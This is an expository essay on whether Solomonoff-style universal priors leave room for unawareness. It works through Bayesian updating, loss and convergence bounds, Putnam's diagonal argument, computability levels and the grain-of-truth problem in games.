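# Whether Universal and Simplicity Priors Leave Any Room for Unawareness

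## The question and the concepts it uses

In epistemology and decision theory, unawareness is the condition of an agent who has not conceived of some possibility. Take a chess player who knows every rule except en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. She advances a pawn two squares, thinking it will be safe there, and her opponent captures it en passant. She had no opinion about the capture, not even that it was unlikely, because she had never conceived of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use a player like this as their example in *Open-minded updatelessness*, and add that she may discover the missing rule midgame.

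A player who knows the rule can still be uncertain whether her opponent will use it. She is aware of both possibilities, can give the capture a probability of, say, 30 percent, and can choose her move accordingly.

The distinction between uncertainty and unawareness is harder to maintain for an agent who starts out with an opinion about everything. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed roughly such a starting point for inductive reasoning. It assigns some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and it is the standard example of a universal prior. Some conclude that an agent who reasons from it can be uncertain but never unaware, because her starting assignment already included whatever she later comes to believe. This is the completeness claim, and assessing it requires a few concepts from the theory of belief and the theory of computation.

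### Unawareness and awareness growth

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson define awareness in terms of decisions. An agent is aware of a possibility if and only if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, someone who forgets to consider her health when choosing a career is unaware of that consideration. The people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, were likewise unaware of climate change, which they could not have weighed when comparing hydropower with coal. From here on, "unawareness" has a narrower sense, in which the agent has never had the thought, because this is the kind that the completeness claim threatens to rule out. The decision test will still be useful because it concerns what an agent can do with a possibility.

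An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions she can currently entertain, and awareness growth is the enlargement of that set. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two pure forms of growth, expansion and refinement, with the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or to buy. At first she considers only whether the rent will rise. Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the apartment. This is inconsistent with both possibilities she had in mind, so it adds a new one to her list, which is expansion. Later she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. This adds nothing inconsistent with her list, but it splits each outcome in which she buys into one with higher rates and one without, which is refinement.

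### Why updating cannot add a hypothesis

Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational degrees of belief, handles the tenant's uncertainty well and, in its usual form, has no place for her unawareness. It begins with a hypothesis space, a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to that list before the evidence comes in, and the probabilities add up to one. When evidence E arrives, the agent conditionalizes: her new probability for a hypothesis H is her old probability for H given E,

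$$P_{new}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence under H, and P(E) is the average of these probabilities over all hypotheses on the list, weighted by the prior. Conditionalization can therefore only redistribute probability among those hypotheses.

Suppose a gambler considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it has heads on both sides, and gives each a probability of one half. The coin then alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses, starting with heads. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so she becomes certain that the coin is fair and stays certain however long the alternation lasts. Yet a fair coin produces that exact run with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, while the hypothesis that something makes the tosses alternate, starting with heads, gives it a probability of 1. She never assigned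 that hypothesis a probability, so the evidence cannot raise it. Had she given it a prior of one in a million, she would now believe it with a probability of about 68 percent. Much of the appeal of universal priors comes from this difference between having a tiny prior and having none.

Evidence also cannot raise the probability of a listed hypothesis whose prior is exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that every possible hypothesis, however improbable, must start above zero. Ordinary-looking priors can break this rule unnoticed. Suppose an unknown fraction of ravens is black, with a prior spread evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. After n black ravens in a row, the probability that the next k are also black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which approaches zero as k grows without limit. "All ravens are black" therefore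 has probability zero however many black ravens have been seen.

People can and do rewrite the list when a new idea comes along, but this is a different operation from conditionalizing. Macé and colleagues are explicit that an agent who revises her prior after awareness growth specifies a new prior over a larger awareness state and does not conditionalize. Steele and Stefánsson likewise describe awareness growth as a revision of the space itself, whereas ordinary learning only constrains the probabilities on it. Strictly speaking, a Bayesian has to fix her class of hypotheses before she sees any data, though *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) concedes that scientists seldom do.

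### Hypotheses as programs

One way to avoid unawareness is to start with a list of hypotheses so long that none could turn out to be missing. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) presents Solomonoff's proposal in this spirit, as a single large class "suitable for all induction problems".

To see what the class contains, suppose that an agent's observations reach her as a string of 0s and 1s. In the setup of *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), the agent has seen some finite string at each point and must state a probability for the next symbol. A hypothesis is then a program. In the simplest case, the program prints the string symbol by symbol. More generally, it calculates a probability for every finite string, so that the probabilities of 00 and 01 add up to that of 0, and so on for longer strings. Hypotheses can therefore also involve chance. The fair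 coin is the short program that gives every string of length t the probability 2 to the minus t. A hypothesis is computable if some such program exists for it. Since every program is a finite text, we can put all of them in one infinite numbered list and give each a positive weight while keeping the total at or below one.

Solomonoff's prior sets the weights by length. The description length of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it on a chosen universal machine, that is, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a fixed translation program. A program of L bits gets the weight 2 to the minus L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. (No complete program may be the opening stretch of a longer one. This condition keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding one.)

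Here is a miniature version with three programs, whose lengths are made up for the purpose.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 01 | Share after 01010101011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 79.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.9% | 97.0% | 0 |
| Print 01 five times, then 1 forever | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 100% |

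Each program's share is its weight divided by the total weight of the programs that still fit the data. The ten-bit program starts with a share well under one percent, and a single surprising symbol at the eleventh place raises its share to 1. On this model the agent has not come up with a new theory of the sequence, though an observer might say she has, because the theory had a weight of 1/1024 from the beginning. With such a short list, the agent could also see data that no program fits. If the next symbol were a 0, all three programs would be ruled out, P(E) would be zero, and conditionalization would require dividing by zero.

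The real thing has no such gap for computable sequences, because it includes every program. Several programs may print the same string x, so its weight is a sum over all of them. With U as the universal machine and |p| as the length of program p, *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the version for finite strings as

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

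in which the shortest program supplies the largest single term. The mixture of all computable hypotheses also has a property called dominance: it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any one member gives it.

Solomonoff's prior combines two features that need not go together. It is universal, in that every hypothesis in a class defined by computability gets some weight, and it is a simplicity prior, in that shorter descriptions get more. The three-program table is a simplicity prior but is not universal, because it leaves out nearly every hypothesis. Someone could also reshuffle Solomonoff's weights so that a particular forty-bit program got most of the probability, and the result would still be universal. The reshuffling has a limit, because at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1000 or more. On an infinite list, the weights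 must therefore eventually become tiny, and nearly all long programs get almost no probability. This follows from the mathematics of infinite sums and gives no reason to think that short hypotheses are true. Some priors penalize something other than length. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes the Speed Prior, a computable alternative that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute.

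A simplicity prior over a restricted class leaves room for unawareness because it omits everything outside the class, so the completeness claim is only worth discussing for universal priors.

### The completeness claim as an argument

Hutter lists avoiding the old-evidence and updating problem among the merits of Solomonoff's model. Roughly, the problem is that if a scientist invents a theory after the data are in, she has already conditionalized on those data, so it is hard to see how they could now raise the theory's probability. A universal class would help because a theory that was in the class from the start would have gained its support as the data arrived. But this is a point about prediction and confirmation, and by itself it has no bearing on what the agent is aware of. Inferring the completeness claim from it requires a further premise, the third below.

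1. Every hypothesis that an agent could ever conceive is computable.
2. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis.
3. An agent whose prior gives positive weight to a hypothesis is aware of that hypothesis.
4. So an agent with a universal prior is already aware of every hypothesis she could ever conceive, and there is nothing left for her to become aware of.

The argument is valid, and it would rule out both of the tenant's experiences. She could not expand her list, because it would already be full. There also seems to be nothing to refine, since each program already fixes a probability for every finite string of observations.

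A similar argument arises in philosophy. Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a rational agent gives probability one to the set of all worlds. Steele and Stefánsson point out that such an agent is supposed to grasp, at every moment, every way the world might be, so her awareness can never expand. They instead build the agent's possibilities out of the propositions she actually entertains and let that set change over time. A critic of the completeness claim can object to premise 3 in the same way.

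Premise 1 is that everything conceivable is computable. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* considers only sequences generated by a computable process. Sterkenburg calls this restriction an inductive assumption. He says that regarding it as truly universal commits us to the view that we can only ever encounter computable sequences, which he finds hard to evaluate. But premise 1 is about what agents can conceive, and people might formulate hypotheses that no program expresses even if nature is entirely computable. One clear example of such a hypothesis would refute the premise as stated, so computability theory can settle a good deal here without physics.

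Premise 2 is true by the definition of a universal prior, but it remains open whether the premise describes anyone. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that Solomonoff's prior is not computable, so no scientist or AI system could use it to make predictions. A bounded agent, one with finite computing time and memory, can have at most a computable approximation of it, so the relevant evidence is what these approximations contain. A related worry is that a hypothesis may have a positive weight so small that the agent acts exactly as if she had never conceived of it, which one might call de facto unawareness.

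Premise 3 carries most of the philosophical weight, and I think it is the least secure of the three.

 

If the chess player has a universal prior over the written records of games, some programs in her class print records that include en passant captures. She therefore gives such records positive probability, which supports the premise. It is much less clear that she could use this probability when choosing a pawn move, as the decision test requires, because she would have to recognize which of infinitely many programs express the rule. Formal models of unawareness from economics and logic bear on whether positive probability is enough. The history of science is also relevant, because it includes theories that nobody had conceived and attempts to reserve probability for them in a catch-all hypothesis (the hypothesis that none of the theories so far conceived is true). Decision problems provide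 a further test, because an agent can predict her observations well while lacking the idea of an action or an outcome.

The answer matters most for agents that commit themselves early. An updateless agent uses her prior to choose a whole policy and keeps to it instead of choosing again after each observation. Macé and colleagues imagine one, Alice, in a game of Chicken against an opponent who can predict her. She settles on never swerving, because an opponent who foresees this will swerve first. Later she realizes that some opponents will not swerve no matter what she does. If the completeness claim is right, this cannot happen to an agent with a universal prior, because her prior already gave such opponents some weight when she chose the policy. If the claim is wrong, Alice must either keep a plan she made without considering these opponents or replace the prior behind it, and conditionalization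 will not give her the new prior. Macé and colleagues worry about advanced AI systems in particular, because competition might push them to commit before they have had time to think of much.

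## What the universal prior provably includes

A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. Several theorems show that even a tiny weight greatly helps an agent who wants to predict, and these theorems are the strongest case for the completeness claim.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four models for predicting sequences, one of which amounts to the length-weighted prior introduced above. He warned in the abstract that he was presenting few rigorous results, and he did not publish the main convergence theorem until 1978.

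### The mixture and its dominance

Number the computable hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and write μᵢ(x) for the probability that hypothesis i gives to the string x and w(i) for its weight. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

ξ(x) is the probability the agent gives, before seeing anything, to her stream of observations beginning with x. Once she has seen x, she conditionalizes on it, so her probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

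In Solomonoff's version, w(i) is 2 to the power of minus the description length of hypothesis i. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof that such weights sum to at most one. A program of L bits, read as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1, covers an interval of width 2 to the power of minus L. Since no program is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their total width cannot exceed one.

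Dominance takes one line to prove:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its i-th term. This holds for any numbered list of hypotheses. Computability matters only because it makes the list so long.

### The cost of starting with a small weight

Log loss measures how badly a predictor has done. Each time a symbol arrives, the predictor loses minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the total loss of a predictor on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x. The mixture's extra loss compared with member i is therefore

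$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu_i(x) = \log_2 \frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i)$$

where the last step is dominance. Sterkenburg stresses that this limit is a constant and holds on every sequence. It does not depend on averaging over sequences or on any assumption about where the sequence comes from.

The earlier three-program list shows when an agent incurs the loss. Suppose the sequence is 01010101011 and then 1 forever, so that the ten-bit program is right. The agent starts by giving that program a share of 0.6 percent. She gives the second symbol, a 1, a probability of 20.5 percent and loses 2.3 bits. She gives the eleventh, also a 1, a probability of 3.0 percent and loses 5.0 bits. She predicts every other symbol with certainty, so she loses 7.3 bits in total, which before rounding is exactly minus the logarithm of the initial share.

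Suppose the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, so its weight is 2 to the minus 1,000. The mixture still loses at most 1,000 bits more than an agent who knew the hypothesis from the start, however long the sequence runs. Over a million symbols, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. By contrast, the gambler who never considered that her coin might alternate loses one bit per toss for as long as she plays. A prior of one in a million for alternation would have limited her total loss to about 20 bits.

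The same bound covers some cases in which the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses, and this estimate approaches the coin's bias whatever the bias is. The rule is a short program, so it corresponds to a member of the list, and the mixture's loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the rule's. Hutter counts it among the advantages of the approach that it performs well in uncomputable environments.

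### Convergence and squared error

If the true source μ is on the list, then with probability 1 according to μ, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol converge to the true ones. Sterkenburg derives this from dominance and Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter add that the agreement eventually extends to predictions arbitrarily far ahead.

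There is also a limit on the total error along the way. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, takes the squared difference between the mixture's probability that the next symbol is 1 and the true probability, and adds these up over the whole sequence. For a source with weight w(μ) and a description length of k bits,

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t (\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\Big] \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln w(\mu) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,k \ln 2$$

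where ξ_t and μ_t are the two probabilities at step t and E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. With k = 1,000 the limit is about 347.

On a deterministic sequence, the figure follows from the log-loss bound. If the mixture gave probability p to the symbol that came up, the squared error (1 − p)² is at most −½ ln p. The total log loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 693 in natural logarithms, so the total squared error is at most 347.

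The log-loss bound also limits the number of bad predictions. On the deterministic sequence, the log loss grows by at least one bit each time the mixture gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The mixture can give the actual next symbol a probability below 99 percent at most about 69,000 times, even if the sequence is infinite.

When the source involves chance, the limit of 347 applies to the average across runs, and a particular run could exceed it. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives limits that hold for nearly every run. For a source with a weight of 2 to the minus 1,000, the predictions' total expected extra log loss over all steps stays below about 17,500 bits in at least 99 percent of runs. The limit on the average across runs is 1,000 bits.

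Hutter also shows that no other prior could improve these bounds by more than a constant, provided a short program can approximate its weights from below. Errors in proportion to the description length are unavoidable for most hypotheses because there are so many of them. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, and no predictor can anticipate most of them.

Past observations can considerably lower the bound on an agent's future errors. Hutter imagines a stream in which every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is then on the order of a million. Once the agent has seen the picture, however, "keep showing that picture" is a short description relative to her data, and Hutter's bound on her future errors drops to a small constant.

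Good predictions also lead to good decisions. Suppose the agent chooses an act at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the act and the next symbol. Hutter compares the mixture agent's expected total loss with that of an agent who knows the source, and proves that the square roots of the two losses differ by at most the square root of 2 ln(1/w) when the mixture agent does worse. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, this bound is about 37, so if the informed agent's expected total loss is 1,000,000, the mixture agent's is at most about 1,076,000.

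### What proponents conclude

Solomonoff calls his method complete, and says it is the only method known to be so. He means that the method will find any regularity in a body of data from a relatively small sample. The convergence theorem supports this property for every computable source. The property concerns what an agent's predictions will come to reflect after enough data, whereas the completeness claim is about what she is aware of.

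Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, writes that Solomonoff's results partly solve the problem of where a prior should come from. One universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though it is itself incomputable.

Hutter's conclusions come closer to the completeness claim. He says that Solomonoff's approach solves the following problems.

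- **Zero priors.** The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable fraction of black ravens, including 1, so "all ravens are black" no longer starts at zero. Hutter works out a simpler case in which half the prior goes to "all black" and half is spread evenly. After n black ravens and no others, the probability of "all black" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99 percent after 100 ravens.
- **Old evidence.** Hutter gives a theory invented after the data a prior of 2 to the minus its description length, which does not depend on whether the scientist knew the data. A theory that merely builds the data in must be at least about as long as the data, so its prior is correspondingly small.
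- **Updating the class.** Adding a theory to a list normally means taking probability from the theories already there. In Hutter's scheme their priors stay the same. He writes that the universal class "includes all hypotheses (including yet unknown or unnamed ones)" from the start, so that updating it is unnecessary, at least theoretically.

The third item is almost the same as the completeness claim, but "unknown or unnamed" is an odd description of hypotheses an agent is already aware of. Hutter seems to mean that the hypotheses have a weight in the mixture, which is all the theorems require.

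Rathmanner and Hutter likewise consider the problem of new hypotheses formally solved, because the class already contains any reasonable hypothesis. They allow that a practical approximation will include only part of the class. Someone who considers a new hypothesis gives it its universal prior and updates on the old evidence as though the hypothesis had been there all along. This solves the problem of what probability a new idea should get, but it assumes that someone has already had the idea. Anyone who uses an approximation therefore still undergoes awareness growth, and the universal prior only determines what probability the new hypothesis gets afterwards.

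Hutter also acknowledges that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, that the results depend on constants and on the choice of universal machine, and that practical approximations are crude. Two years later, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* still listed zero priors and old evidence among the problems on which the theory had to be tested, and said that the tests might reveal a flaw.

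### What the guarantees are about

These theorems all concern the probabilities that an agent gives to a stream of symbols, and agents with different hypotheses can give nearly the same probabilities. Solomonoff's prior has two standard definitions. One mixes all computable hypotheses, including those that involve chance. The other mixes only programs that print a fixed sequence, which do not involve chance. Hutter points out that the two definitions agree on every string to within a constant factor. Hypotheses without chance can match those with chance because uncertainty about which fixed sequence is true can produce the same probabilities. For example, an agent who thinks two symbols are already settled, and gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of a quarter each, predicts them exactly as she would predict two tosses of a fair coin.

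An agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic can predict coin tosses about as well as one that has the concept of a chance process. A proponent could reply that the deterministic list implicitly contains the fair coin, as a weighted combination of hypotheses. That seems right if "containing" a hypothesis only means giving the right probabilities to observations. But the premise that an agent is aware of any hypothesis it gives positive weight needs a stronger sense of "containing". Hutter himself says that the aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment.

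The theorems also assume that the agent only observes the stream. In Hutter's decision result, the agent's action affects her loss but not which symbols come next, and no single loss can exceed 1. Neither condition holds for someone deciding whether to start a war. Hutter mentions that the theory extends to environments that react to the agent, but the bounds above do not by themselves cover those environments.

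The bounds are also weak early on. A predictor that gives every symbol a probability of 1/2 loses exactly one bit per symbol, so the guarantee for a deterministic 1,000-bit hypothesis is no better than ignorance for the first 1,000 symbols. Under squared error, the same predictor loses 1/4 per symbol, and the guarantee becomes informative only after about 1,386 symbols. The bounds also don't specify when the errors will occur. Hutter notes that a limit on the total gives no guarantee about the next observation. For example, a source may print 1 a million times and then switch to something else, and the agent may make most of its errors at the switch.

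Finally, the agent in these theorems conditionalizes after every symbol. In the three-program example, the ten-bit program rose from 0.6 percent to certainty only because she updated as the symbols arrived. If she had to fix all her bets before the first symbol, she would choose them with that program at 0.6 percent, and a 1,000-bit hypothesis would have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Convergence would not help her, because she would have no later bets to improve.

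## What computability theory shows the universal prior leaves out

The guarantees for the universal mixture apply to an agent who can evaluate a sum over every computable hypothesis, which no program can do. For any agent whose predictions a program can calculate, the proof of this also constructs a specific computable hypothesis that she has left out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by logical means how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* reconstructs the argument from two conditions. If the observations follow a computable pattern, then after enough observations the definition must always give the next instance of the pattern a probability above one half. These probabilities must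 also be computable. Putnam proved that no definition meets both conditions.

The proof takes any computable predictor, a program that reads the symbols so far and calculates a probability for the next one, and builds a sequence that it predicts badly.

1. Run the predictor before any symbol has appeared. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Run the predictor on everything written so far and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
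3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The predictor gives every symbol in this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per step, or at least a million bits over a million steps. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own, and someone who had that program would predict every symbol without loss.

If the predictor is Laplace's rule from the previous section, its first probability for 1 is 1/2, so we write 1. Its probability for another 1 is then 2/3, so we write 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The result is 101010 and so on, the alternating coin that the gambler in the earlier example never considered. An agent could add alternation to her list, putting half her prior on it and half on Laplace's rule. But her new predictions also come from a program, and the construction now gives 0110101010 and so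 on. She can add that sequence too, but the construction will then produce another. However often she extends her list this way, it remains computable and still omits some computable sequence.

These hypotheses are missing outright. Suppose the sequence z built against a computable mixture ξ did have some positive weight w in it. By dominance, the mixture would give every opening stretch of z a probability of at least w, while the construction keeps that probability at or below 2 to the minus t after t symbols:

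$$w \;\le\; \xi(z_1 z_2 \dots z_t) \;\le\; 2^{-t}$$

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that no program can calculate Solomonoff's prior. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. The prior's weight on the first n symbols would then be at most 2 to the minus n. But the prior gives every computable sequence a fixed positive weight, and its weight on the first n symbols can never fall below that. A fixed weight of 2 to the minus 1,000, for example, would lead to a contradiction at the 1,001st symbol, and any other positive weight would eventually do the same.

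Carnap replied by narrowing the class to laws on which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. This restriction gives up completeness. It excludes Putnam's example of a law that makes exactly the prime-numbered positions red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. In the paper that Carnap was answering, Putnam had already maintained that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well.

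Under Putnam's preferred method, a scientist accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone eventually proposes it, she will come to accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg, drawing on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that this method depends on an outside supply of proposals. No program could generate a supply that included every computable hypothesis, and a Bayesian with access to the same supply would do equally well. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer his method to Bayesian updating. It does show that any computable reasoner, Bayesian or not, needs awareness growth, meaning new hypotheses from an outside source, to be sure of finding every computable pattern.

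### Probabilities that leak

Putnam's construction requires us to know the predictor's probabilities. The modern version of Solomonoff's prior, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, weakens this requirement.

The underlying difficulty is that no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses. It would have to recognize which programs go on producing output forever and which get stuck, and no general method can do that. Levin's solution was to admit the ones that get stuck. Take a program that prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything else. It contributes its weight to the strings 0 and 01, but to neither 010 nor 011, so the probability of 01 can be larger than the probabilities of its two continuations combined. A function ν that permits such a shortfall is a semi-measure:

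$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \;\le\; \nu(x)$$

If the earlier list of three programs also includes a four-bit program that prints 01 and then gets stuck, an agent that has seen 01 gives a probability of 34 percent to 0 as the next symbol and zero to 1. The remaining 66 percent goes to no symbol.

We can approximate the weight of any string from below by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it finishes printing the string. The total rises towards the true value without ever passing it, but we can never tell how much further it will rise. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable. A single program can list all the lower semicomputable semi-measures, which is impossible for the computable hypotheses, and a mixture of these semi-measures with suitable weights is itself on the list. Putnam's construction fails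 against such a mixture because a lower bound of, say, 0.4 leaves open whether the true probability exceeds one half.

The repair works for the probabilities of whole strings, but an agent needs the probability of the next symbol, which is the ratio of two string probabilities. Her estimates of those two can only increase as her search finds more programs, but the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs she has found have weights adding up to 2/64 for x and 1/64 for x followed by 1, so she estimates a 50 percent chance that the next symbol is 1. She then finds a program with a weight of 2/64 that prints x followed by 0, and her estimate falls to 25 percent. Later she finds one with a weight of 4/64 that prints x followed by 1, and her estimate rises to 62.5 percent.

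Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions of Solomonoff's prior are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which is Putnam's construction with a wait before each 0. Suppose we keep writing 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so the prior must eventually give another 1 a probability above one half. If we could compute a rising lower bound that converges to this probability, we could wait until the bound passes one half and then write a 0. We then go back to writing 1s until the bound passes one half again. Repeating this produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which the prior gave a probability below one half. This contradicts the prior's convergence on every computable sequence.

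Leike and Hutter show that the universal prior's predictions are limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but we never learn whether they have settled. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol can also add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter examine two ways to correct this, and the more thorough one makes the predictions harder to compute.

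| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value to any precision we ask for | Laplace's rule |
| Lower semicomputable | Lower bounds that rise to the value | Solomonoff's weight for a string |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that settle eventually, at an unknown time | Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol, also after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one |
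| Beyond limit-computable | No series of estimates that reliably settles | Solomonoff's prior after removing every program that gets stuck, on some universal machines |

If we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for the best of them, Putnam's argument applies again in its original form. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, we can compute a limit-computable predictor's probabilities and write the opposite of the symbol it favors each time. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, so the predictor fails on a sequence in the class it was supposed to cover. Sterkenburg shows that this happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a classification of problems in which each level adds an oracle for the halting problem of the level below.

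In practice, making a prediction from estimates that only settle eventually means stopping the calculation at some point and using the current estimate. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable again and Putnam's original argument applies. If no program could make that decision, it is hard to see in what sense anyone could obtain the predictions.

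### Worlds that no program can produce

An ideal agent with exact access to Solomonoff's prior avoids these difficulties, since every computable hypothesis is on her list. But we can still construct a sequence against her, in which each symbol is 0 if Solomonoff's prior gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. She loses at least one bit per step on this sequence, so by the argument above, every hypothesis on her list must give it a vanishing probability. No program expresses the sequence, yet we can conceive of it, since we have just defined it. The first premise of the completeness claim, that every conceivable hypothesis is computable, is therefore false.

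A halting oracle is a more natural example than this sequence, whose definition mentions the agent's own prior. Suppose an alien hands over a box and says that it is a halting oracle. The claim is coherent, even though Turing proved that no ordinary program can do what the box supposedly does. As Ord and Kieu explain in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, and a box that answers questions about ordinary programs need not be an ordinary program. But the agent's list contains no hypothesis on which the box answers correctly for every program.

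Adding more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagines a version of Solomonoff's method whose hypotheses are all those describable in some richer logic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, a sufficiently strong logic can't define truth for its own statements. If an alien claimed to have a device that decides the truth of every statement in the logic, this stronger method would therefore give the claim probability zero, while a person would give it some small positive probability. One commenter objected that the device is impossible because we could ask it about its own answers. Dai replied that the device decides only statements of the logic, not statements about the universe it sits in, so it can't be asked that question.

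Believers in universal induction have a good response: the agent loses very little by lacking these hypotheses, because the log-loss bound holds on uncomputable sequences too. Suppose the box reports that a program searching for a counterexample to some conjecture will never stop, and a person who trusts the box predicts that nobody will find one. Her rule of predicting from the box's answer is computable, because the answer is already among her observations, so the mixture includes the rule and soon does about as well. She also can't work out the box's answers in advance any better than a program could. Sterkenburg compares this defence with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, on which we cannot prove that induction will succeed but can hope to show that it succeeds if any method does. He also points out a weakness in the defence. If the methods worth considering are the computable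 ones, they don't include the mixture, which is uncomputable.

The ideal agent predicts the box's answers far better than any person does. Of the first million programs, some number k eventually stop. A short program that contains k can run all million side by side until k of them have stopped, then print the box's answers, 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Specifying k takes about 20 bits, so the agent's total loss over the million answers is at most about 20 bits plus the length of some fixed instructions. As with the evenly spread prior about ravens, the agent predicts the next case almost perfectly while giving the general law a probability of zero. The universal prior removes this problem for ravens but not for halting oracles, though for oracles the problem has no effect worth worrying about on any finite set of predictions.

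We could try to keep the missing hypotheses by giving probabilities to sentences instead of programs. A language that includes arithmetic can express "This box answers correctly for every program." *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines the consequences for computability. In an influential framework due to Gaifman and Snir, every truth of arithmetic gets probability one. If a formula of arithmetic could define such probabilities, then "has probability one" would define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. So these probabilities lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, much further from being computable than Solomonoff's. Gaifman and Snir respond by requiring definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences, but Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the expressive power that arithmetic was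 included to provide. Their own framework uses provability instead of truth, which brings the probabilities back within the hierarchy, though they are still not computable.

### Worlds that contain equal reasoners

An agent is much more likely to meet another reasoner than a halting oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each picks heads or tails, Alice wins if they match and Bob wins if they differ. Each has a universal prior over computable opponents and plays the best response to it. That response depends on the prior's predictions, which no program can calculate, so in general neither player's strategy is computable and neither prior includes the actual opponent. Bob also plays much as Putnam's construction would, because he tries to do whatever Alice thinks less likely.

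Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Kalai and Lehrer (1993). Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that class. Tiny classes are easy to find. For example, if each player is certain from the start that the others will play their parts in a particular Nash equilibrium, everyone is right and there is nothing to learn. For richer classes, the results after 1993 were largely impossibility results.

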